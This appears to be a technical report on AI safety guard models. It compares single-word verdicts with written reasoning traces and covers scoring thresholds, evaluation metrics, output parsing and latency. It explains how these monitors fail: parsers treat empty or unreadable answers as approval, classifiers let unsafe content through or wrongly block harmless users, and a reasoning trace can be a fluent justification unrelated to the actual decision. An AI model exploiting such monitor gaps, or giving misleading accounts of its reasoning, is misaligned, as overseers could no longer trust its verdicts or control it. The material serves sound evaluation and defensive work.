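# Short verdicts and written reasoning in AI safety classifiers

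## What guard models do and how their answers are judged

A guard model is a classifier that reads the messages going into or coming out of an AI system and decides whether each one is safe or unsafe under a written policy. Developers use guard models alongside a main model, the system that does the user's task, such as a chatbot or a coding assistant. A guard model that checks requests can stop one for a phishing email before the main model replies, and one that checks replies can hold back a harmful reply even if the request looked innocent. The main model usually has safety training of its own, and the guard model is there for cases where that training fails. OpenAI calls this layering "defense in depth" in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025).

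Most current guard models are small language models too. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for safety classifiers, tested 18 of them, with between half a billion and 20 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Many guard models give their decision, called a verdict, as a single word, "safe" or "unsafe", and add a short category code such as S1 for the part of the policy that the content violates. Others write several sentences of reasoning first.

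### Prompts, responses and policies

Checking a request and checking a reply are separate tasks, and the same conversation can pass one check and fail the other. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), which introduced an early and much-copied guard model, gives the standard example. A user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the AI system tells them to go to the zoo and steal one. In prompt classification, the guard model judges only the user's message, and the right verdict is "safe" because the user asked about a purchase. In response classification, it judges the reply, and the right verdict is "unsafe" with the code for criminal planning. The same model does both tasks, and only the wording of its instructions changes, from checking the "User" to checking the "Agent".

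The opposite mismatch, an unsafe prompt with a safe response, is also common because main models often refuse. In Wu and colleagues' data, 57% of the prompts were unsafe but only 45% of the final responses were, even though two of the four responding models had been altered to stop refusing. A guard model that reused its verdict on the prompt for the response would get many of these cases wrong.

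Meta, which makes Llama Guard, tells developers to leave the reply out when they check a prompt, but to include the prompt when they check a reply. The prompt can change whether a reply is safe. For example, "Mix them in equal parts" is harmless if the user asked about oil and vinegar but dangerous if they asked about some cleaning products. Refusals can still cause problems when the prompt is included. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide warns that a refusal can be flagged if it discusses the harmful subject it is declining to help with.

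A guard model's verdict has meaning only under a policy, which lists the harm categories and the rules for what violates each. Under the original Llama Guard policy, for example, if a user expresses an intent to harm themselves, any reply that doesn't link to health resources is a violation, even if it is entirely supportive. The policy for Llama Guard 3 has a category for specialized financial, medical or legal advice, which a tax adviser's chatbot would routinely violate. Developers can edit the categories because the policy is part of the text that the guard model reads. One guard model, gpt-oss-safeguard, is built to apply whatever policy the developer supplies. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends that a policy have four parts: instructions, definitions of key terms, criteria that separate violating from acceptable content, and short examples close to the boundary.

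Earlier moderation tools did not take a policy as input. Google's Jigsaw unit built one of the best known, Perspective API, to score online comments for toxicity, insults and threats. It will shut down on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. OpenAI's Moderation API, which is still running, returns a yes-or-no flag and a score for each of 13 fixed categories, plus one overall flag, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). A classifier of this type learns what to flag from thousands of labeled examples and never receives the policy, so changing the policy means retraining it. Inan and colleagues objected to the fixed policies, and also said that no available tool treated the user's messages and the AI system's messages as different problems. They proposed a language model that reads the policy and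 writes its verdict as text. Newer models still take this approach. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes one that takes its policy as a plain yes-or-no question and gives its verdict in a single token.

### Tokens and reasoning traces

Language models read and write in tokens. A token can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space, as Sebastian Raschka explains in an introduction to the subject. To write, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a long answer takes many consecutive steps, according to Raschka. Engineers can speed this up by storing intermediate results so that the model does not recompute them, or by having a smaller model draft several tokens for the larger one to check together, but a long answer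 still takes longer than a short one.

In the original Llama Guard, "safe" and "unsafe" are each one token, so the verdict takes a single step, and the probability of that token can serve as a score. A reasoning trace, the text in which a model works through the case before giving its verdict, might take eighty steps. Because every token depends on the ones before it, the trace can, at least in principle, change the verdict, whereas an explanation written after the verdict cannot.

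In this report, a label-only guard is a guard model trained to give its verdict without a reasoning trace. A reasoning guard, like the one Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) introduced in *GuardReasoner*, is trained to write a reasoning trace before its verdict.

### One case, two answers

Take an invented case. An employee asks a company chatbot for a doctor's note excusing three days of absence, on the letterhead of a named clinic. The employee adds that the note is for a course in which personnel staff learn to spot forgeries. The chatbot writes the note, signature and all. Under the policy, S2 covers non-violent crimes, including fraud. A label-only guard checks the response and writes:

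> unsafe
> S2

A reasoning guard checks the same response and writes:

> The user wants a medical note from a clinic that has not examined them. The reply supplies a finished note with a doctor's name and signature, ready to hand to an employer. Using it to obtain sick leave would be fraud, which falls under S2. Nothing in the conversation suggests a legitimate use.
>
> unsafe
> S2

Both answers work equally well for a developer whose program has to decide whether to show the note, but the first arrives sooner. The program can block the reply based on the word "unsafe" alone, and it can use "S2" to choose which warning the user gets or which team receives the case.

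An evaluator who runs ten thousand such cases against human labels will also score the two answers identically. If the label for this case is "safe", both guard models raised a false alarm. The trace is useful to the evaluator only afterwards, for finding out why the errors happened. If fifty traces all omitted a purpose the user had stated, the evaluator would have a specific problem to fix.

The human reviewer who handles the employee's complaint gains the most from the trace. The reviewer can learn from "S2" which rule was at issue, but not whether the guard model missed the remark about the course or considered it and still judged the note too easy to misuse. A reviewer who knows the conversation can see in seconds that the last sentence of the trace is false. The reviewer can be less sure that this sentence caused the verdict, because a model can write a fluent justification that had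 little to do with its decision.

NVIDIA publishes a real pair of this kind for Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B, a guard model whose reasoning developers can switch on or off. A user asks how to shoplift without getting caught, and the assistant refuses. In both modes, the expected output marks the prompt as harmful and the response as unharmful. With reasoning on, the output begins with two sentences that place the request under S21, illegal activity, and identify the reply as a refusal. With reasoning off, the output includes neither the category code nor the explanation, so the reader can't see which rule the model applied or why.

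Some output formats fall between a bare verdict and full written reasoning. OpenAI's guide describes a bare 0 or 1, a 0 or 1 with a category label, and a fuller record with a short rationale and the numbers of the rules involved. It recommends the bare digit when speed matters more than knowing the reason for the verdict. OpenAI reports that its reasoning guards take considerable time and computing power, and that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labeled examples can still outperform them. It considers reasoning most useful when policies change quickly, training examples are scarce, or a well-explained label matters more than a fast one.

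### Measuring the verdicts

Evaluators can count how often a guard model's verdict is right, whatever else the model writes. Suppose a test set contains 100 unsafe responses and 1,000 safe ones. The guard model gives each response a verdict score, the probability it assigns to "unsafe", and flags those that score at or above a chosen threshold. The invented counts below show the same guard model at two thresholds.

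| | Total | Flagged at the lower threshold | Flagged at the higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe | 100 | 80 | 45 |
| Truly safe | 1,000 | 50 | 10 |

Recall is the share of unsafe items that the guard model flags. At the lower threshold, it flags 80 of 100, so recall is 80%. Some authors instead report the false negative rate, the share of unsafe items missed, which is 20% here. The false positive rate is the share of safe items that the model flags, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are unsafe. Of the model's 130 flags, 80 were correct, so precision is about 62%.

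F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the lower threshold, this comes to about 70%. The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of precision and recall, so a guard model cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything or almost nothing.

To find recall at 1% false positives, the evaluator raises the threshold until the guard model flags at most 1% of safe items, then measures the share of unsafe items it still catches. In the table, this is the higher threshold, with 10 false alarms and a recall of 45%. The model is the same in both columns, but at the higher threshold it misses almost half of the unsafe items it caught at the lower one.

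Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasoning's Razor* that this strict setting is the one that matters in practice. On a large service, a classifier that wrongly flags 10% of harmless queries blocks legitimate requests from millions of users, and they say the tolerable rate is often below 1%. Precision also falls when most traffic is safe. With the same lower threshold and 100 unsafe responses, but 10,000 safe ones, recall is still 80% and the false positive rate is still 5%, but the 500 false alarms reduce precision to about 14% and F1 from 70% to 24%. An F1 score from a test set that is half unsafe is therefore a poor guide to performance on a service where nearly all requests are harmless.

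Another measure, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), summarizes precision and recall across all thresholds, with 1 as the best value. Inan and colleagues reported that Llama Guard scored 0.945 on prompts from their own test set and 0.626 on ToxicChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. ToxicChat's labels follow a different definition of harm, so some of that gap may reflect disagreement over policy rather than poor classification. All of these measures depend on how the test items were labeled, since "truly unsafe" means that a person or a model labeled the item unsafe under a particular policy. For Llama Guard, those labels came from Meta's own specialist testers. For TRACE, they came from a majority vote of three AI models, and people reviewed the items where no model in the majority could support its label with an exact quotation from the text.

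On TRACE, the 18 guard models averaged an F1 of about 76% on prompts and 71% on final responses. Google's ShieldGemma models flagged far too much safe content, while Llama Guard 4 and several others mostly erred by letting unsafe content through. PolyGuard-8B had the highest F1 on prompts, at 91%. It caught about 90% of the unsafe prompts but also flagged 9% of the safe ones, which is close to the rate Chegini and colleagues give as their example of an unacceptable classifier. The F1 score doesn't show how many unsafe prompts it would still catch at a threshold strict enough to reduce false alarms to 1%.

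## How a short verdict becomes a score and a decision

A developer can adjust a guard model's threshold only if there is a number to compare with it. Llama Guard and similar models answer in words, but the software that runs them also has a probability for every word the model could have written, and the verdict score comes from those probabilities.

### Llama Guard's two lines

Llama Guard's input is a single block of text with four parts. The template for Llama Guard 3, in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, starts with the task of checking for unsafe content in either "User" or "Agent" messages. The policy comes next, as a list of categories from S1 (violent crimes) to S13 (elections), with or without a full description of each. The third part is the conversation, and the fourth is a set of instructions that limit the assessment to the last message from the chosen role and specify the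 answer's format.

The first line of the answer must be "safe" or "unsafe". A second line follows only if the first is "unsafe", and it lists the codes of the violated categories, separated by commas, as in "S1,S2". The original Llama Guard, from 2023, had the same layout but used the letter O in place of S. Llama Guard 4, from April 2025, keeps the layout. In NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview*, a question about making a bomb gets the answer "unsafe" and then "S9", the code for indiscriminate weapons.

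A tokenizer is software that cuts text into tokens. The one Inan and colleagues use makes each verdict word a single token, so the probabilities of those two tokens at the first step are the probabilities of the two verdicts.

Suppose a different tokenizer split "unsafe" into "un" and "safe". The first step would give only the probability of "un", which could also begin "unclear" or "unable". To get the probability of "unsafe", the developer would have to run a second step and multiply the two probabilities. If "un" had a probability of 0.30, and "safe" had a probability of 0.90 after it, the result would be 0.27. Tokenizers differ between model families, and even within one tokenizer, "Unsafe" and "unsafe" are usually different tokens. A developer who switches to a guard model built on another base model needs to check again how the verdict is tokenized.

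### From raw scores to a decision

To turn the model's raw scores for the tokens in its vocabulary into probabilities, the software raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Only two tokens matter for the verdict, so developers often divide by the total for those two alone:

P(unsafe) = e^u / (e^u + e^s)

Here u and s are the raw scores for "unsafe" and "safe". Suppose s = 2.0 and u = 0.6. Then e^s is about 7.39 and e^u is about 1.82, so the verdict score is 1.82 / (1.82 + 7.39), or about 0.20. The classifier would label this content safe at a threshold of 0.5 but unsafe at a threshold of 0.15.

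The result depends only on the gap between the two raw scores. A threshold of 0.5 flags content when u is at least as high as s. A threshold of 0.15 also flags content when u is up to about 1.73 lower than s. In the example, u is 1.4 lower, so only the 0.15 threshold flags the content.

If the software always picks the likelier token, the word it prints matches a threshold of 0.5. A developer who reads only the text is using that threshold, perhaps without having chosen it. With a threshold of 0.15, the decision in the example is "unsafe", but the model still prints "safe". It also prints no category code, because it lists codes only after "unsafe". The developer can insert "unsafe" and let the model continue, but the resulting codes would explain a verdict to which the model gave a lower probability.

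Inan and colleagues use the probability that the first token is "unsafe" as the score, without dividing by the two-word total. The two methods agree when nearly all the probability is on "safe" and "unsafe", but differ when other tokens have some of it. For example, if "safe" has 0.60, "unsafe" has 0.15 and other tokens have 0.25, the direct score is 0.15 and the two-word score is 0.20. The two-word score would also be 0.20 if "safe" had 0.08 and "unsafe" had 0.02, even though other tokens would then have 0.90 of the probability. A developer who uses the two-word formula should therefore also monitor the two words' combined probability.

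A verdict score measures how strongly the model favors one word over the other, so a score of 0.20 does not guarantee that one in five such messages is unsafe. To find out how often messages with a given score are unsafe, a developer has to compare scores with labeled examples. If the scores did match real frequencies, the developer could set the threshold by weighing how bad each kind of error is. A threshold of 0.15 would suit a service that considers one missed unsafe message nearly as bad as six false alarms.

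The best threshold can also differ between tasks for the same model. Alibaba's *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) evaluates a guard model whose verdict is a category token, using a threshold of 0.5 for prompts and 0.8 for responses.

A poorly chosen threshold can make a classifier look much worse than it is. In Inan and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's Moderation API caught only 25% of unsafe prompts at a threshold of 0.5, with a precision of 87%. Its AUPRC, which measures performance across all thresholds, was 0.764. The API had given many of the prompts it missed higher scores than safe ones, and a lower threshold would have caught more of them.

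Results for ShieldGemma vary even more. Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) reports the F1 at the best threshold for each test set. The model with 9 billion parameters reached 0.694 on ToxicChat and 0.821 on OpenAI's moderation test set. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) used the word the model wrote as its verdict, and reports F1s of 0.181 and 0.234 for the same model. The threshold explains only part of this drop, because Padhi and colleagues also gave ShieldGemma only its policy on dangerous content, which leaves out hate speech and harassment, and used a different selection from ToxicChat. Still, the model's scores contained much more information than its words. On ToxicChat, a randomly chosen unsafe prompt had a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one about 85% of the time.

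Padhi and colleagues found that ShieldGemma let most unsafe content through, while Wu and colleagues found that the ShieldGemma models flagged far too much safe content. Whether a guard model is too strict or too lenient depends on the particular combination of model, policy and threshold.

Scores are also useful before a guard model is finished, because they identify uncertain cases that verdict words alone would not. Padhi and colleagues used early versions of Granite Guardian, IBM's guard model, to score unlabeled conversations, then sent human labelers 1,000 of those with scores close to 0.5, where the model was least certain.

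### What a developer can read from each format

Guard models differ in what they write, and so in what a program can extract from their answers.

| Output | Example | What the text provides | Where a score can come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| "safe" or "unsafe", then codes | Llama Guard | One verdict and the violated categories | The first token |
| "Yes" or "No" | ShieldGemma, Granite Guardian | Whether one stated rule applies | The "Yes" or "No" token |
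| Three levels | Qwen3Guard | A verdict with a middle level, a category and, for responses, whether the reply is a refusal | The word for the level |
| Several named fields | Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Separate verdicts on the prompt and the response | The verdict word in each field |
| No text | Stream Qwen3Guard | Nothing | The model's output layer, for each level and category |

ShieldGemma checks for one type of harm at a time. The input contains a single rule, such as the one against hate speech, and the model answers "Yes" if the message violates it and "No" if it doesn't. To get an overall score, Google runs the check for each type of harm and takes the highest result. The developer learns which rule produced the flag, but has to run the model several times, and the false alarms add up. If six checks each wrongly flagged 1% of safe messages, and their errors were independent,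 together they would wrongly flag almost 6%. Llama Guard can work the same way if the developer lists only one category in the policy.

Google's formula for the score has two extra settings:

score = (e^(y/T) + α) / (e^(y/T) + e^(n/T) + 2α)

Here y and n are the logarithms of the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". With T = 1 and α = 0, the values Google used for its published results, this formula is the same as the two-word formula. Raising T moves every score toward 0.5 but keeps the scores in the same order as long as α is 0. Raising α mostly affects answers where neither word is likely. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.02 and "No" has 0.08, the score is 0.20 with α = 0 but 0.40 with α = 0.1. If the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.80, the same change moves the score only from 0.20 to 0.25.

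"Yes", "yes" and "yes" with a space before it are separate tokens, so Padhi and colleagues combine their probabilities. They take the 20 most likely first tokens, add up the probabilities of those that contain "yes" in any form, do the same for "no", and divide the "yes" total by the sum of both totals. For example, suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.30, "yes" has 0.10 and "No" has 0.55. Counting only the capitalized words gives a score of 0.35, and counting all three gives 0.42. Taken literally, the paper's matching rule would also count "not" and "unknown" as "no". If none of the 20 tokens contains "no", the score is exactly 1, and a threshold cannot separate messages with that score.

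IBM has since changed the format. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* introduces version 4.1 of Granite Guardian, released in April 2026. According to the model card, IBM Research's *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B*, developers can switch the model's reasoning on or off. With reasoning off, the answer starts with an empty pair of reasoning tags, followed by "yes" or "no" inside score tags. Version 3.3 also puts its answer in score tags, as shown by the code in IBM's online documentation. A separate add-on, described in IBM's *Granite Guardian Library*, puts the word in the "score" field of a JSON object, a structured text format. In all three, the "score" is a word, not a number. Software written for the 2024 version would read part of a tag as the first token. To calculate a numerical score, it now has to find the "yes" or "no" and read the probabilities at that position.

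The Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) adds a third verdict between "safe" and "unsafe". This verdict, "controversial", is for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or the policy. To create training labels for it, the team trained a stricter and a more lenient model on half of the data, had both label the other half, and then swapped the halves. The team labeled content "controversial" where the two models disagreed. Developers can treat this verdict as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode).

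The better choice depends on the test set. The table gives F1 in percent for the model with 8 billion parameters, on English prompts.

| Reading | ToxicChat | OpenAI Moderation | Aegis | Average of seven test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 68.9 | 68.8 | 91.4 | 86.2 |
| Loose | 82.8 | 81.3 | 76.0 | 86.3 |
| Better of the two on each set | 82.8 | 81.3 | 91.4 | 90.0 |

The Qwen team's headline average of 90.0 uses the better reading, strict or loose, for each test set. With a single reading throughout, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, a competing guard model. *YuFeng-XGuard* reports the readings separately on ten sets of prompts and shows a similar pattern, with 77.7 for strict, 78.1 for loose and 79.4 for PolyGuard. A developer who knows how strict their own policy is can reasonably pick a reading in advance, but they would have to pick the better one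 for every test set to reach 90.0. The choice matters much less for English responses, where the strict average is 83.6, the loose average is 82.4 and the best earlier model reached 79.9.

The Qwen team also trained a 4-billion-parameter version without the middle level. Its F1 on ToxicChat was 71.1, compared with 80.9 for the loose reading of the three-level version. Raising the two-level model's threshold might have produced much of the same gain, but that model has only one result for each test set, so the comparison does not show that a third level is better than a movable threshold. The third level is most useful when a developer can see only the model's text output, because it offers a choice between two degrees of strictness.

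Some guard models output several fields in one answer. Qwen3Guard gives a category with its verdict and, when it checks a response, also labels whether the response is a refusal. NVIDIA's Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B labels both the prompt and the response. A program can then distinguish a harmful request that the main model refused from one that it answered, without running the guard model twice. But the probabilities in a later field partly depend on what the guard model wrote in earlier ones, so if the verdict on the prompt comes first and is wrong, it can affect the verdict on the response.

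A classifier can give a verdict without generating text by using a classification head, a small output layer that converts the model's internal state directly into probabilities for a set of labels. Stream Qwen3Guard has one head for prompts and another for responses, and each gives probabilities for the three levels and for the harm categories. The output needs no parsing and cannot be malformed. However, the labels are fixed, so a developer cannot add a category by editing the input.

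The response head produces a new verdict after every token of the main model's reply. The Qwen team flags a reply only when two tokens in a row are judged unsafe or controversial, so that a single odd token doesn't stop it. The heads were slightly less accurate than the version that writes text. With the better reading for each test set, the 8-billion-parameter model's average F1 fell from 90.0 to 88.3 on English prompts and from 83.9 to 81.1 on English responses.

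### When the answer is misread

Evaluators usually extract written verdicts with a parser, code that looks for expected patterns. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety evaluation of Arabic language models, uses one to get the verdict, category and refusal label from Qwen3Guard's answers. A parser fails when the model writes an answer in a form the programmer did not expect.

The simplest parsers search for a single word. Searching for "safe" fails because "unsafe" contains it. According to its documentation, Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail library searches Llama Guard 3's answer for "unsafe" and accepts the content if the word is missing. This handles both expected answers correctly, but it would also treat an empty answer or a refusal to do the task as approval, and "this is not unsafe" as a violation. The library does not return a score for Llama Guard, so developers who use it cannot set their own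 threshold.

IBM's parser returns an empty value if it cannot find the score tags. A program that blocks content only when the value is "yes" will then let the content through. A developer can avoid this by treating unreadable answers as a third outcome, and either blocking the content or sending it to a person. A length limit can also cut an answer short. NVIDIA's sample code for Llama Guard 4 stops the answer after ten tokens, which is enough for the verdict and a few codes but might not be enough for a longer list.

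A parser can also read the word correctly but reverse its meaning. In Granite Guardian, "yes" means that the text meets the criterion, and developers can write their own criteria. In one of IBM's examples, the criterion is that each line of a poem starts with a capital letter, so "yes" is the good outcome. Mozilla.ai's software treats "yes" as a violation and would reject the poems that follow the rule. In its guide to *GraniteGuardian*, Mozilla.ai therefore tells developers to phrase every criterion as something that should not happen.

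Unexpected text affects evaluations too. Inan and colleagues tested ordinary Llama 2, the model they had built Llama Guard from, on ToxicChat without further training. It did not produce "safe" or "unsafe" as instructed, so they gave it an AUPRC of zero. That score reflects the model's failure to follow the format, not how well it could recognize toxic messages. The probabilities it assigned to the two words at the first step might still have ranked the messages better than chance. An evaluator who counts unreadable answers separately can distinguish a failure to follow the format from a failure to recognize toxic messages.

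Some services don't give developers the probabilities, so Inan and colleagues could not calculate an AUPRC for GPT-4 in 2023. They could report only that its written verdicts caught 95% of unsafe prompts with a precision of 72%, and they could not trade some of that recall for fewer false alarms. By July 2024, Google could get the probability of GPT-4's first token through OpenAI's interface, and *ShieldGemma* reports an AUPRC of 0.847 for it on Google's own test prompts. Microsoft's Azure service returned a coarser score, a severity level from 0 to 6 for each category, so Inan and colleagues could choose among only six thresholds.

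If the guard model's probabilities aren't available, a developer can ask it the same question many times, with random sampling switched on, and count how often it answers "unsafe". This takes much more compute than a single run, and the estimate is imprecise. If the true probability is 0.20, an estimate from 20 runs will typically be off by about 0.09, and one from 100 runs by about 0.04.

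## Fast automatic evaluation with short verdicts

### Two kinds of evaluation

A developer choosing a guard model compares its verdicts with existing human labels to measure its mistakes. A developer about to release a chatbot can use a guard model to estimate how often the chatbot produces unsafe output. They send the chatbot thousands of prompts, run the guard model on its replies and count the "unsafe" verdicts. Because nobody has labeled these replies, the guard model's mistakes go unnoticed in the count.

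Both tasks can run without a human reader if a program can find the verdict in every answer. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* compared guard models on 7,232 labeled prompts. The models answered in different formats, so software converted each answer to "safe" or "unsafe" and then calculated an F1 score for each of three test sets. The headline score is the unweighted average of the three F1 scores, so that ToxicChat, with 5,083 of the prompts, does not dominate it.

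Some evaluations don't need individual labels. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) describes a guard model that NVIDIA ran on 18,776 items from three tests of general ability with images and documents. NVIDIA assumed that every item was safe, so each "unsafe" verdict counted as a false alarm. The model can write a reasoning trace first, but the verdict still follows on a line that begins "User Safety:", where a program can find it. Automatic evaluation therefore works with reasoning guards too, though a short verdict without the reasoning saves time and computing power.

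### What a reasoning trace costs

Liu and colleagues measured how many tokens and how much time reasoning adds. They trained two versions of the same 8-billion-parameter model on the same number of examples: one that gives only a label, and one that also reasons, called GuardReasoner. They ran both on one NVIDIA H100 graphics processor with vLLM, software for running language models efficiently. The label-only version averaged 17.09 tokens and 13.87 milliseconds per query, compared with 260.26 tokens and 35.77 milliseconds for GuardReasoner.

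Writing a trace increased the number of tokens about 15-fold but the time only about 2.6-fold, partly because both versions have to read the same input before they write anything. If time grows linearly with output length, the two measurements imply a fixed time of about 12.3 milliseconds per query plus 0.09 milliseconds for each token written. The fixed time makes up nearly all of the label-only version's total.

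The other reason is batching, which means processing many queries at once. To write one token, the processor has to read all the model's parameters from memory. At two bytes per parameter, that is 16 gigabytes, which takes an H100 nearly 5 milliseconds. A single query could not get a new token every 0.09 milliseconds at that speed, so the software must have been writing the next token for dozens of queries during each pass through the parameters. The 35.77 milliseconds is therefore the average processor time per query, and a user would wait much longer for a single verdict.

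The table compares the two versions on four measures. The last two rows are rough estimates, the first for an input of 500 tokens and the second for the writing steps alone.

| | Label-only | Reasoning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens written | 17 | 260 | 15 |
| Processor time per query, in batches | 13.9 ms | 35.8 ms | 2.6 |
| Tokens processed, input included | 517 | 760 | 1.5 |
| Time to write one answer, alone | 0.08 s | 1.2 s | 15 |

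Throughput, the number of queries finished per second, matters most to an evaluator. At the measured speeds, the label-only version would process the 17,100 items in Liu and colleagues' 13 test sets in about 4 minutes, and GuardReasoner would take about 10. A million replies would take the label-only version about 4 hours and GuardReasoner about 10. An evaluator who finds the reasoning traces useful can usually accept the extra time.

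Latency, the time from sending one request to getting the answer, matters more on a live service. Airbnb uses a small language model to check whether content breaks its policy on pricing, and the content can't appear until the check is done. Gibson and Elmalaha report in *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost* that a score has to arrive within 200 milliseconds and that their model takes less than 100. A reasoning guard with a 250-token trace would have to write each token in under a millisecond to meet that deadline. According to its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, OpenAI avoids some of this delay by running its own reasoning classifier only on content that smaller classifiers select, and sometimes by running it in the background while the user carries on.

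Training costs more too. GuardReasoner's two training stages took 30.5 processor-hours in total, compared with 21.3 for the label-only version.

### Estimating total computation

A much larger ratio appears in Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*. Na trained LeanGuard, a label-only guard with 395 million parameters that was about as accurate as a reasoning guard with 1.24 billion. LeanGuard is an encoder, a model that reads the whole text in one pass and outputs label probabilities without writing anything. Na estimates that it needs about 100 times less computation than the reasoning guard, using this formula:

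cost of reasoning guard / cost of LeanGuard ≳ (T + 1) × (P_reasoning / P_LeanGuard)

Here T is the number of tokens in the trace, and each P is a model's parameter count. The reasoning guard has about 3.1 times as many parameters as the other model. With a trace of 100 tokens, the formula gives 101 × 3.1, or roughly 300. Na rounds this to "two orders of magnitude".

The formula assumes that the reasoning guard processes the whole input again for every token it writes. Standard software stores intermediate results, so each new token requires processing only one token. The computation is then roughly the number of parameters times the number of tokens processed. For a 500-token input and a 250-token trace, the reasoning guard processes 750 tokens and LeanGuard processes 500. The reasoning guard also has 3.1 times as many parameters, so it needs about 5 times as much computation. For a 100-token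 input, it needs about 11 times as much. Most of the hundredfold reduction in computation disappears, and much of what remains comes from LeanGuard being a smaller model.

The formula is a better guide to latency. A reasoning guard still has to make about 250 passes in sequence for a 250-token trace, while LeanGuard makes one. Na designed LeanGuard partly for robots, whose control software needs a verdict within a fixed time. A robot handles one request at a time, so it can't batch many requests into each pass.

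### Measuring latency

Encoders have also been fast in direct tests. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) introduced an encoder with 0.3 billion parameters. Its input lists the tasks and their possible labels before the text to be checked. The model scores every label in one pass, so it can judge safety, harm category and jailbreak strategy (the trick a user tries to get past the main model's safety training) at the same time. A guard model that writes its answers would need more tokens for each extra task.

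The table gives the results on one NVIDIA A100 processor. The three middle columns show latency in milliseconds for single requests of different lengths. The last column shows throughput for 256-token inputs in batches of 16.

| Guard model | 64 tokens | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens | Items per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLiGuard, 0.3 billion | 26 | 32 | 73 | 253 |
| Qwen3Guard, 4 billion | 421 | 428 | 454 | 2.3 |
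| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 426 | 428 | 486 | 19 |
| ShieldGemma, 27 billion | 85 | 138 | 314 | 19.6 |

ShieldGemma has more than three times as many parameters as the larger Qwen3Guard model, but it answered five times as fast on the shortest inputs because it generates only one token, while Qwen3Guard generates several lines. ShieldGemma's latency nearly quadrupled as the input grew, because it spends most of its time processing the input. Qwen3Guard spends most of its time generating output, so its latency rose by only 14%. Although neither model writes a reasoning trace, the difference between one token and a few lines can still determine which is faster.

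In batches of 16, the two models were about equally fast. Batching spreads the time for Qwen3Guard's many writing steps over 16 items, but does much less to reduce the time ShieldGemma needs to read each item with its 27 billion parameters. ShieldGemma would therefore finish a large evaluation only slightly sooner, which a developer comparing the two on latency alone would not expect.

GLiGuard's speed advantage of up to 16 times over the larger Qwen3Guard model is partly due to the test software. Zaratiana and colleagues ran the other guard models with the basic text-generation function of Hugging Face's Transformers library, which is simpler than vLLM. GuardReasoner takes 35.77 milliseconds per query, or about 28 queries per second, compared with 19 for the larger Qwen3Guard model, even though GuardReasoner writes a long trace. The comparison is loose because GuardReasoner ran on a faster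 processor and different inputs, but it suggests that software and hardware can matter as much as the answer's length. The smaller Qwen3Guard model's throughput is also suspicious because it stayed at about 2.3 items per second for every batch size, while the larger model's rose from 2.5 to 19. There is no obvious reason why a smaller model of the same design would gain nothing from batching.

GLiGuard's F1 averaged 87.7 on five sets of prompts, compared with 89.4 for PolyGuard, the best model tested. On four sets of responses, it averaged 82.7, compared with 84.1 for Qwen3Guard. On individual sets, GLiGuard led Qwen3Guard by 14 points on SafeRLHF, a set of model replies, but trailed it by almost 18 on XSTest, which includes harmless exchanges that resemble harmful ones. Zaratiana and colleagues chose the rule for combining GLiGuard's labels by comparing averages on the same test sets. The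 safety label alone averaged 87.0 on prompts.

*GLiNER Guard* (2026) introduced a family of encoders. One took 0.019 seconds per request, compared with 0.744 for WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter guard model that writes its answers. Larger models that write their answers were better at checking responses and handling languages other than English.

Artificial Analysis used more realistic software for its latency test, running the models with vLLM or SGLang, another efficient system, on newer B200-class processors. Each model answered 20 warm-up requests that did not count, then 450 prompts, one at a time. Several models, including Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B and Granite Guardian 4.1, took the test both with and without reasoning, so the time added by the trace can be separated from the differences between models. Artificial Analysis ran the benchmark in partnership with NVIDIA, which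 makes several of the guard models tested, but says it carried out the analysis independently.

The measured latencies cover the full answer, so a developer who reads only the first verdict token could wait less. OpenAI's moderation model was available only over the internet, so its latencies include time spent on OpenAI's servers and the connection to them, while the other models ran on the test machines.

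The delay a user notices also depends on whether the classifier checks the prompt or the response. A service can check a prompt while the main model starts working on it, which hides some or all of the delay. Checking a response may mean holding back text that is ready to show, so the user has to wait.

### When the guard model is the measuring instrument

A developer measuring a chatbot's unsafe output wants the true rate, but the guard model reports the share of replies it flags. That share includes the unsafe replies it catches and the safe ones it flags by mistake:

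observed rate = recall × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose 5% of a chatbot's replies are unsafe, and the guard model has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. Out of 10,000 replies, 500 are unsafe and the guard model catches 400 of them. It also flags 475 of the 9,500 safe replies. That makes 875 flagged replies, so the observed unsafe rate is 8.75%, and more than half of the flagged replies are safe.

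The direction of the error depends on the true rate. The table uses the same guard model throughout.

| True rate | 0% | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 5% | 5.75% | 8.75% | 20% | 42.5% |

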